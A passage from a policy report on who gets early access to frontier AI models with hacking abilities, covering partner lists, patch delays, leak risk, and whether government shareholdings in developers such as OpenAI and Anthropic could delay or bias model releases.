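OpenAI also lets security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into products they sell, so their customers benefit without using the models directly. It extended this arrangement in August, in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A small hospital is more likely to get help through such a product than through its own place on a government list, though it still has to afford the product and act on the warnings. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits on the programme's home page, *Daybreak*.

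### Whether repairs arrive in time

Anthropic reports that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average may be longer, because the figure is from May and could cover only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were probably the easier ones.

GPT-5.6 was limited to partners for 13 days, but maintainers typically take two weeks to patch a flaw. If a partner had found a flaw on the first morning, the maintainer would typically have finished the patch a day after the public got the model, and users would still have had to install it.

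The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users can update. Adding the average repair time gives a rough minimum for a useful partner stage:

14 + 45 = 59 days

EO 14409 allows a partner stage of that length but doesn't require one. Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That gap was barely long enough for flaws found in the first few days and too short for those found in May.

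Hospitals can take longer than 59 days to install a security patch. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Many hospital trusts in England still hadn't installed it 59 days later, on 12 May, when the WannaCry worm began using the flaw and disrupted about a third of all trusts in England.

Such delays have ordinary causes. A hospital can't restart a scanner while a patient is in it, and may need the manufacturer's approval before changing the software. A utility may wait for a planned shutdown. A small firm may have nobody whose job is to install updates. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what flaw the patch fixed.

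Anthropic's repair figures stop when a maintainer publishes a patch, so they don't show how long hospitals, utilities or small firms remain exposed. That period matters more for judging a partner list than the number of flaws found. CISA already scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that volunteer, so it could publish repair times by sector without naming anyone.

This evidence favours putting software vendors on the list before the organisations that use their products. One fix from a vendor can protect thousands of hospitals. Most hospitals cannot access the source code of the programs they run, so they would gain more from staff to install patches than from early use of the model.

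### The chance of a leak

Every partner added to a list is another organisation whose staff, computers or contractors could let the model out. Suppose that each of *n* partners has the same chance *p* of a compromise during the access period, and that the partners' risks are independent. The chance of at least one compromise is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 partners and a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 20 partners, it is about 18%. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured rate.

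| Chance of compromise per partner (illustrative) | 20 partners | 100 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |

Better security at each partner can offset the added risk of a longer list. If each partner carries a 0.1% risk, 200 partners carry the same total risk as 20 partners at 1% each. This is a good argument for requiring hardware keys and monitoring, and for refusing partners that can't manage them.

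The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each partner has a 1% chance of a leak each month, the chance of at least one leak among 100 partners over three months is about 95%. A leak therefore becomes likely if the partner stage lasts long enough for repairs.

Partners' risks aren't independent, because many partners use the same contractors and cloud services. For a given chance *p* that any one partner leaks, shared weaknesses make it less likely that anything leaks, but more likely that several partners fail together.

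The harm from a compromise also depends on what is stolen. Glasswing's partners never held the weights, so a thief with a stolen login could use Mythos Preview only until Anthropic noticed and closed the account. A stolen file of unpatched flaws would be worse in one respect, because nobody could revoke access to it.

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly got in through a supplier's systems and did not use the model for hacking. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access about two weeks later. The leak therefore seems to have come from Anthropic's own suppliers, which a calculation based only on partners leaves out.

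### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has shared dangerous information with selected outsiders since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Security companies sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically learn about flaws two weeks before Microsoft publishes the patches, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. The companies use the time to update their products so that customers have some protection on the day a flaw becomes public.

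Information has leaked from the programme. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement. In 2021, Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked information that helped hackers attack its Exchange email servers.

The most serious suspicion of a leak came in 2025, after hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to attack as many as 400 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*. Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the "likeliest scenario" was that a member had used the information to build the attacks (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint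 Flaw*). The timing suggests a leak, but the attackers could have found the flaws themselves, and nobody has publicly proved that a member leaked them.

Microsoft responded by giving some members written descriptions instead of working attack code. The rule applies to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Because it depends on a member's legal duties, Microsoft didn't have to prove that any particular company was guilty.

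MAPP's history suggests that 1% a month is too high an estimate of the leak risk from a well-chosen partner. With 50 members at that rate, Microsoft would expect a leak about every two months, but only a handful of suspected cases are publicly known from 17 years. Some leaks surely went unnoticed. The risk could also be higher for a frontier model, because it is a more tempting target than a single software flaw and many more employees at each partner may use it.

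Microsoft kept the programme because it judged the protection was worth occasional leaks. The same judgment could support a partner list for AI models, as long as officials assume a leak may happen and plan how to cut off access quickly. Reducing what each partner gets, as Microsoft did, is often easier than finding partners who will never leak, and most defenders don't need a model that will write a complete attack.

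### Competition and favouritism

De Mooy calls the approved list "industrial policy without accountability". A company that has a new model months before its competitors can use it for ordinary work as well as security. A bank on the list might write software faster or build a better fraud detector, while a smaller bank waits for the public release.

The advantage partners gain from early access is probably small when the partner stage lasts 13 days. It could be large if access lasts for months, and repairs require that much time. Developers could reduce the advantage by limiting partners to defensive work, as OpenAI does through its approved-use rules, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether an engineer is repairing a payment system or improving it.

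Secrecy also favours large AI developers. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish its August framework and argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The best reply is that few small developers have models strong enough to review. That might justify briefing only a few companies, as officials did in August, but the others still need to know the rules before their models get that strong.

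Officials could also use the list to reward friends and punish critics. In WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of possible "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. There is no public evidence that officials have excluded a partner for political reasons. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry reasonable, and outsiders can't check a list whose members and criteria are secret.

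A list also gives officials influence over the partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises prospective partners that the government may ask them for sensitive information and continuing cooperation. A company that depends on early access will find it hard to refuse.

Leaving the choice to developers wouldn't remove favouritism. Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers in early releases, according to CNBC. Developers have an obvious reason to please these customers, while officials may care more about a water utility that buys very little AI. The clause in EO 14409 could therefore improve on private selection if officials used it to add defenders that developers had neglected.

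### Researchers and allies

A list written for large organisations can easily leave out independent researchers. They find many serious flaws and can test a developer's claims, as Schneier wanted someone to do for Mythos. A university group may have weaker security than a bank, but it can be given a monitored account on the developer's servers. Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for future expansion, and OpenAI already admits approved individuals to Daybreak.

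Access for allied countries is less settled. Ten days before the June order, Anthropic announced an expansion to more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. OpenAI said in June that it had made access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. Sources briefed on the August framework told Axios it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

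Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted "only in some cases". The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, while the White House was limiting their access to frontier models. A State Department official told The National that protecting critical technology is compatible with building such a coalition.

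A government can reasonably keep a model from a partner with poor security, but excluding organisations because they are foreign weakens American defences as well. For example, the lead developer of cURL, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, lives in Sweden, and American companies depend on his fixes.

### Criteria based on function

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for selecting trusted partners by what each organisation does. Anthropic already used a rough version of this approach when it estimated how many people an attack on each new Glasswing partner could affect.

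A threshold of 100 million people suits a company that makes widely used software. A rural hospital would never reach it, even if it were the only hospital within two hours. NIST could write separate criteria for each kind of organisation. A vendor might have to show how many critical systems use its software and how quickly it can issue a patch. A hospital or utility might have to show that losing its computers would endanger people, and that it or a contractor could act on what the model found. Every partner would need to meet the same basic security rules.

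Officials could publish such criteria with little loss of secrecy, because they could still withhold the names of partners that thieves might target. A small company could then see what it lacked and more easily challenge an unexplained rejection. The criteria would still leave room for judgment about which systems are critical, so applicants would need written reasons for a refusal. Partners would also need written reasons for a removal, since an official who can change the list "at any time" could otherwise ignore the criteria once a partner had been admitted.

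## Equity stakes: which ownership rights give control

Reviews and partner lists deal with one model at a time, but a stake in a developer could affect every model the company trains for as long as the government keeps its shares. Altman, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have all supported some public ownership of AI companies, though only Sanders wants to use it to influence what the companies build. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the power it gives. A single share can let its holder forbid a plant closure, while the holder of 10% of a company may have promised to vote as the board recommends.

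### Five rights that can come with a share

A share usually combines several rights, which a company's lawyers can separate. The right to income covers any dividends and the proceeds when the holder sells. Voting rights let the holder help elect directors and decide on mergers or changes to the charter, the company's basic legal document. Shareholders don't normally vote on product decisions, such as whether to release a model. A board seat gives the holder's nominee one vote among the directors and access to the papers that managers prepare for the board.

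Shareholders have only limited access to company records. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books, but in 2025 the state limited this mostly to formal documents, such as financial statements and board minutes. A shareholder might learn that directors had discussed a model's hacking ability but could not demand to test the model. CAISI already tests models without owning any shares.

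Shares can also carry consent rights. A golden share carries one or more of these rights and often has little or no economic value. Banks often get similar rights in loan agreements, so a government could have a consent right without owning any shares.

| Right | What the holder can do | What a government would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Collect dividends or sell the shares | Income |
| Votes | Help elect directors and decide on mergers | Direction, if it has enough votes |
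| Board seat | See board papers and vote with the other directors | Information and a part in decisions |
| Access to records | Inspect formal documents | A little information |
| Consent right | Forbid a listed act | A veto, which it can trade for conditions |

### What Altman and Trump have proposed

Altman suggested to the Trump administration in early 2025 that the government take stakes in the major AI companies, according to a person cited in Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary's *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. By early June officials and OpenAI were discussing a voluntary transfer of shares but had not settled any terms, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*.

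In July, the Financial Times reported the most specific version of the proposal, which Ziady (2026) summarises in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Each leading American developer would put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends from it. The newspaper's sources described "early conversations", and it was unclear whether any developer other than OpenAI supported the idea. The reported terms covered the size of the stake and where the shares would go, but did not include a board seat or a consent right.

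The same sources thought the plan might need an act of Congress. One likely reason is that the Constitution forbids paying money out of the Treasury without an appropriation, so even if OpenAI offered the shares, officials could not send the dividends to citizens until Congress approved the spending.

Trump's public remarks have also been about money. On 5 June he told reporters on Air Force One that the American public could become "a partner with the companies" and that this would "make them rich". In a TIME interview on 28 September, he said he would not nationalise the frontier developers. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then pointed to the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made on Intel.

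Anthropic seems to have stayed out of these talks. Both the company and the administration denied discussing a stake. But Anthropic doesn't oppose public ownership in principle, and has suggested a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) as a way to influence the industry and spread its profits.

By December 2026 neither the government nor any frontier developer had announced an agreed stake.

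### The Sanders bill

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from certain AI businesses, including AI data centres, chips for them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. The companies would have to pay in newly issued voting shares, giving the Treasury 50% of each company immediately afterwards.

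The press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls this a "50% tax on the stock", which could suggest that a company with 100 shares would issue 50 more. That would give the government only a third:

50 / (100 + 50) = 33.3%

To reach the 50% in the bill, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new shares to the government. Somebody who owned 10% before the tax would own 5% after it. From then on, the company would have to issue one share to the government for every share it issued to investors or employees.

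A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could remove them only for misconduct or serious failings in the job. The commission would cast the government's votes, publish how it voted, and put as many representatives on each company's board as the government's shares allowed. Those representatives could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of the company's profits, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

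Sanders's office says that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Exactly half the votes would be enough for that, because a tied vote normally fails, but the commission would need at least one ally to make a company do something new. If the commission's representatives held half the board seats, they could stop the board from approving a model launch. But if the managers launch models without asking the board, the representatives could not block a launch unless that practice changed, and a tied vote would not be enough to change it.

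The bill also requires the government to get half of each class of shares, including any special ones. Anthropic has two classes of a single share each, one controlled by its founders and one by a trust that elects most of its directors. The Treasury would presumably get a second share of each. The government and the trust could then disagree about who should fill most of the board seats, and the bill has no way to break the tie.

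Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. A developer is more willing to delay a release if its rivals do too, but the commission could own half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic and still be unable to ask both to hold back their next models for a month. It might get around this by applying the same published safety rule to each company separately, but a rival could argue that the effect was the same. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and this clause would make that harder.

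The payments to citizens also depend on cash that the companies may not have. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at the valuations from their last funding rounds before the bill, would come to only about $0.9 trillion, so most of the fund would have to be shares in other companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers. Fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends. Anthropic was valued at about $1.8 trillion in November, so half the company would be worth $900 billion, and a 5% payout on that half would be $45 billion a year. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell its shares. This protects the government's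 votes, but citizens would probably get far less than $1,000 a year unless the companies paid much larger dividends.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. That control ends in January, but he will then have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with some public ownership, but not 50%, and he and Trump have since favoured a voluntary scheme (LPE Project, *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*).

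### What 5% is worth, and how many votes it has

A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. It would be worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI was reportedly seeking by the autumn.

If the company creates new shares for the government, it has to issue slightly more than 5%, because the new shares also increase the total. For every 100 existing shares it must issue *x* new ones, where

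x / (100 + x) = 0.05, so x ≈ 5.26

Everyone else's holding shrinks by 5%, so an investor with 10% of the company ends up with 9.5%.

The government's part of the votes can be much smaller than 5%. Suppose that the founders own 10% of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. Out of 100 shares, the founders' 10 carry 100 votes and the other 90 carry 90. If the government holds 5 ordinary shares, its part of the vote is

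5 / (100 + 90) ≈ 2.6%

The founders have 52.6% of the votes, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Doubling the government's stake to 10% would double its votes to 5.3%, but the founders would still have a majority.

### From owning shares to delaying a model

A government that owns all of a company controls it, but one that owns 5% can use its stake to postpone a launch by a month only if four conditions hold. Its shares must carry votes that it can use as it likes. It must have enough votes to choose directors. Those directors must do what it wants. And the board must either decide when models are released or be willing to overrule the managers who do.

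A government stake gives no control through voting if the government accepts non-voting shares or promises its votes in advance. At most of the leading developers, even voting shares would not let the government choose the directors, because founders or a nonprofit choose them.

The third is doubtful even if the government gets a director of its own. Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever nominated them. A director who voted against a profitable launch only because the White House disliked it would risk a lawsuit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public interest as well as profit, and a director could honestly conclude that a delay was right. But the director would have to reach that conclusion and then persuade the other directors. This is why the Sanders bill needs its clause on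 directors' duties.

In practice, boards usually leave product launches to managers. Directors who object to a launch can instruct the chief executive to delay it or replace the chief executive, but replacement is a drastic step for a month's delay. A small shareholder who wants different directors generally has to wait for the annual meeting.

All four claims must be true for the government to get a month-long delay through its shares. It might also get the delay without them, as it did with GPT-5.6 in June, when it owned none of OpenAI. If a government that owns shares makes the same request and the company agrees, the shares may have played no part in the company's decision.

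American rules on foreign investment already distinguish between owning part of a company and controlling it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign holding in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. It is much less concerned with an investor that only wants a return.

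Two foreign state-backed investors hold large stakes in frontier developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic in November, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, had a stake in Anthropic worth about $15 billion at the listing price, or 1% of the company. Neither investor is publicly known to have influenced the release of a model. Both have good reason to avoid rights that would invite an American review, but their agreements with the companies are private.

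### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic disclosed how it divides power in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), which American companies file before listing their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public.

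| Class | Holder | Votes | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

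The rights in the table come from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A government with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general votes, because Class A shares carry 49.9% of those votes. It would have no vote on most of the board, because only the trust elects those directors. The trust's single share pays nothing, but it gives the trust more influence over the board than owning every Class A share would.

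The trust can dismiss the chief executive or stop a launch only through the directors it elects, who might be slow to act or disagree with it. Its trustees are supposed to include experts in AI safety and national security, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders own roughly 9% of the company, so the invented example with ten-vote shares was close to the real case.

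Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies have long used staggered terms to slow down hostile takeovers, and they would also slow down a government that tried to change the board by winning votes.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold 980 million of them at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, at a total valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as the Ukrainian site UA.News reports in *Сінгапурський фонд GIC має намір зберегти інвестиції в ШІ-компанію Anthropic*. A government can now buy Class A shares on the open market without asking Anthropic, provided that its legislature has approved the money. But even a buyer that took every share in the offering would have got only about 5% of the company:

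81.3 / 1,500 ≈ 5.4%

The listing therefore makes it easier for a government to earn income from Anthropic, but it does not change who controls the company. Officials who want control still have to negotiate with Anthropic or pass a law.

A small stake would not give control of OpenAI either. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation got about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft got about 27% without that right. Later funding rounds will have changed the percentages, but under this structure an investor with 5%, or even 27%, cannot choose the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has more than half the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Google's founders have long had a majority of the votes at its parent company, and Musk has shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

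### Intel, US Steel and ByteDance

The Intel stake, Trump's favourite example, gives the government almost no control. In August 2025 the United States took about 9.9% of Intel's shares in exchange for $8.9 billion that it had already promised the company under two programmes to support American chipmaking. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government received no board seat. In its announcement, Intel called the holding passive, with no special access to information, and said that the government would vote with the board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the government income, but the directors would decide how it voted on most matters.

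One part of the Intel deal does affect a company decision. The government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. Intel can still sell the business, but the sale could cost its other shareholders a great deal if the share price was well above $20. A developer could give the government a similar option that took effect if the developer released a covered frontier model before a review had ended, which would make early release expensive without prohibiting it.

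The US Steel deal is more relevant to model releases. In June 2025 the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, after the US government required a golden share as a condition of approval. The share lets the president block certain acts, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad, cutting promised investments or closing plants before agreed dates. It also lets the government appoint one director, but it pays no dividends.

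The government threatened to use its golden share in US Steel within three months of receiving it. US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, in the autumn of 2025, but to keep paying the workers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick called the chief executive and warned him that Trump would use his powers under the golden share. The company dropped the plan. This is clearer evidence of control than anything in the Mythos case, because US Steel had told its workers about the plan before the government intervened.

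The golden share in US Steel worked without any change to the board or a vote of shareholders. But it covers only the acts it lists, and these do not include selling a new kind of steel. A similar share in an AI developer might stop the company from moving a data centre out of Ohio without affecting which models it releases.

With its small stakes in internet companies, China relies more on people inside the company. In 2021 a company backed by the Chinese internet regulator bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and got one of its three board seats, which it gave to an official who had worked on internet policy. According to press accounts, the subsidiary's charter gives the investor a say over strategy, senior appointments and content. State investors have taken similar 1% stakes in parts of Weibo and Alibaba.

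A director with those rights could probably delay a model that the subsidiary developed. But ByteDance says this subsidiary holds licences for some of its Chinese video and news services, and a company can train and release a model through a different subsidiary. American officials negotiating for rights in a developer would have to make sure those rights covered the whole group. Covering the whole group matters less in China, where the regulator can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing to register it.

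| Case | Stake | Votes and board | Consent rights | Could it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 9.9% | Votes mostly follow the board, no seat | None | No |
| US Steel | One golden share | One director | Over listed acts | Only if the list included releases |
| ByteDance subsidiary | 1% | One of three directors | A reported say over content | Perhaps, within that subsidiary |
| Altman's proposal | 5% | No board seat reported | None reported | No, on the reported terms |
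| Sanders bill | 50% of every class | Half the votes, and directors to match | None, but a tied vote fails | Yes, if the board approves releases |

### A golden share for model releases

A government that wanted to use ownership to delay model releases would do best to ask for one share with one consent right. The developer's charter could bar the company from giving a covered frontier model to outsiders without the government's written consent, which would be granted automatically after 30 days unless officials gave reasons for refusing. This would make the voluntary period in EO 14409 binding. A later president could not cancel the requirement by revoking an executive order, though an administration that disliked it could approve every release.

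The clause would have to settle questions that the order leaves open, such as which versions, offered to which users, count as a release. It would also have to name the office that decides. The US Steel share gives the decision to the president, who would be poorly placed to judge whether a model can write exploits.

A court could enforce the charter clause if it acted before the launch, but once a company had published a model's weights, a ruling would come too late to get them back. The clause would also bind only the companies that agreed to it, so a new developer or a Chinese one could release an equally capable model the next day.

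Few developers would volunteer to give the government a golden share, so it would need something to offer in exchange. In the US Steel case, it could block a $14 billion sale. Anthropic was in a similar position for 18 days in June, when only Lutnick could let it serve its customers again, and it promised early access to its future models. He could have asked for a golden share instead. A company that agrees under such pressure might later argue that the government had no right to demand the share, particularly if a court found the export controls unlawful.

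Two American states have obtained something close to a release clause without owning any shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025 because it affected a charity. OpenAI accepted a set of commitments before they agreed not to oppose the reorganisation. One commitment lets the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee consists of OpenAI directors, so state officials can't order it to stop a launch, but they can go to court if OpenAI takes away the committee's power to do so.

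## The government as both shareholder and regulator

If the government took shares in a frontier developer, it would own part of a company whose releases it also reviews. After Altman's 5% offer became public, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it considered limiting an OpenAI release. The argument runs as follows:

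1. The stake gains value when the company does.
2. Safety restrictions, such as a delay or a forced withdrawal, lower the company's value.
3. The same government holds the shares and decides on the restrictions.
4. So the government will restrict the company less than it otherwise would.

The conclusion also rests on the unstated premise that the officials who decide on restrictions care what the shares are worth. It covers two different harms: laxity, where the government is too lenient with the developers it partly owns, and favouritism, where it treats them better than their rivals.

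### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for any share that pays dividends or that the holder can sell, whether or not it carries voting rights, but not for a golden share like the one in US Steel, which brings in no money.

The second is usually true in the short run, because a developer can't sell a model that officials are holding back, but it is less certain over a longer period. Anthropic lost its public model for 19 days in June, yet investors valued the company much more highly by November. It might have been worth even more without the suspension, but the suspension did no obvious lasting damage. A strict rule can also raise the value of the largest developers if smaller ones can't afford to follow it.

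The executive branch as a whole is both shareholder and regulator, and sometimes a single department is both. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby count about 30 federal equity investments since January 2025. The Commerce Department made 17 of them. It also administers the export controls that Lutnick used against Anthropic and contains the centre that tests models. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, made seven.

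The unstated premise, that officials would care about the value of the government's shares, is harder to establish, since no official would personally receive the dividends. Their reasons to care would be political. In the opinion column *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, Mukunda recalls how Republicans attacked President Obama in 2012 over Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a federal loan guarantee. The same loan office had backed Tesla, but Tesla's success did little to protect him. Mukunda argues that shares would put more pressure on politicians than loans do, because anyone with a phone could check their value every day.

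Trump already cites the government's gain on Intel when reporters ask about stakes in AI companies, so at least one important official cares about the profits. But Stan reports that in a TIME interview where Trump cited that gain, he threatened penalties over rogue AI agents, so his interest in profits had not led him to promise leniency.

The government already has a financial interest in developers through corporate tax. It takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, which for a profitable developer is worth far more than 5% of the dividends. A stake would therefore add less to the conflict of interest than it first appears to. It would still add something, because shares can be valuable even when a company is losing money and paying little tax, and because traded shares have a published daily price, unlike future tax receipts.

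Chip exports already create a more direct conflict. Under a rule from January 2026, the government takes part of the proceeds when it licenses certain AI chip sales to China, an estimated 15–20% according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Commerce controls these sales to protect national security, but the government earns nothing from a sale that Commerce refuses. By contrast, if the government delayed a model from a company in which it held 5%, it would lose only a small part of its investment.

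### Four objections

Supporters can reply that the stake is small relative to the federal budget. A 5% stake in OpenAI worth $62.5 billion would be less than 1% of annual federal spending, which is roughly $7 trillion. Even if a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, which would be a severe reaction, the government would lose $6.25 billion on paper, or about eight hours of spending. Politicians might still worry about a loss that budget officials could ignore. The Solyndra loan guarantee became a political controversy even though it was for only $535 million, about 80 minutes of federal spending at the time.

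A separate fund could hold the shares, so that the officials who review models would not be responsible for its results. This would help with both laxity and favouritism, provided that the president couldn't direct both the fund's managers and the reviewers. But a fund that pays dividends to citizens gives voters a reason to want lenient regulation. Trump seems to see the change in public opinion as an advantage. He told reporters that once Americans benefit from AI, "they're going to like it better" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

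Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman proposes, would remove much of the government's motive to favour one contributor over another. Some motive would remain, because delaying a model would hurt OpenAI's value more than that of Google's parent company, which earns most of its money from advertising. Equal stakes would not address lax regulation, because every restriction would cost the government money. They might also worsen favouritism against companies outside the fund. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that a government shareholder would protect incumbents and the well-connected.

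Equal stakes also require every developer to take part, and Anthropic seems to have stayed out of the talks. If only OpenAI gave up shares, an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market would raise the value of the government's investment by removing a competitor.

The last objection is that a government has an interest in the whole economy, so it loses money when a dangerous model harms other companies. A simple model shows how far this helps. Suppose that a delay costs a developer *L*, and that without the delay there is a probability *p* of a cyberattack that costs everyone else *H*. The government collects a fraction *t* of all income in tax and owns a fraction *s* of the developer. If it cares only about its own finances, it will delay the model when

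t × p × H > (t + s) × L, or p > (1 + s/t) × L/H

Without shares, the government delays the model when the chance of an attack (*p*) is greater than the developer's loss (*L*) divided by everyone else's (*H*). This is also the right rule if everyone's losses count equally. With hypothetical losses of $10 billion for the developer and $200 billion for everyone else, the government should delay the model if *p* is above 5%. Given that federal taxes take about 17% of national income, a 5% stake raises that threshold to about 6.5%, and a 50% stake raises it to about 20%.

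The objection therefore answers the concern about lax regulation well when the government's stake is small, but poorly when it is as large as the one in the Sanders bill. The model also depends on officials taking the attack as seriously as the delay. But the share price would fall on the day they announced the delay, while the attack might come after the next election or never happen.

| Objection | Does it answer favouritism? | Does it answer laxity? |
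|---|---|---|
| The stake is small | Partly, if officials think about the budget rather than headlines | Partly, for the same reason |
| A separate fund holds the shares | Partly, if it is independent of the reviewers | Partly, though citizens still profit |
| Every developer gives an equal stake | Mostly, among those that contribute | No |
| The government has an interest in the whole economy | No | Mostly at 5%, much less at 50% |

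### Utilities, hospitals and oil rigs

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how American environmental regulators treat publicly and privately owned facilities. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as a facility's size, its past violations and the income of the surrounding county.

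| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
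| Fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

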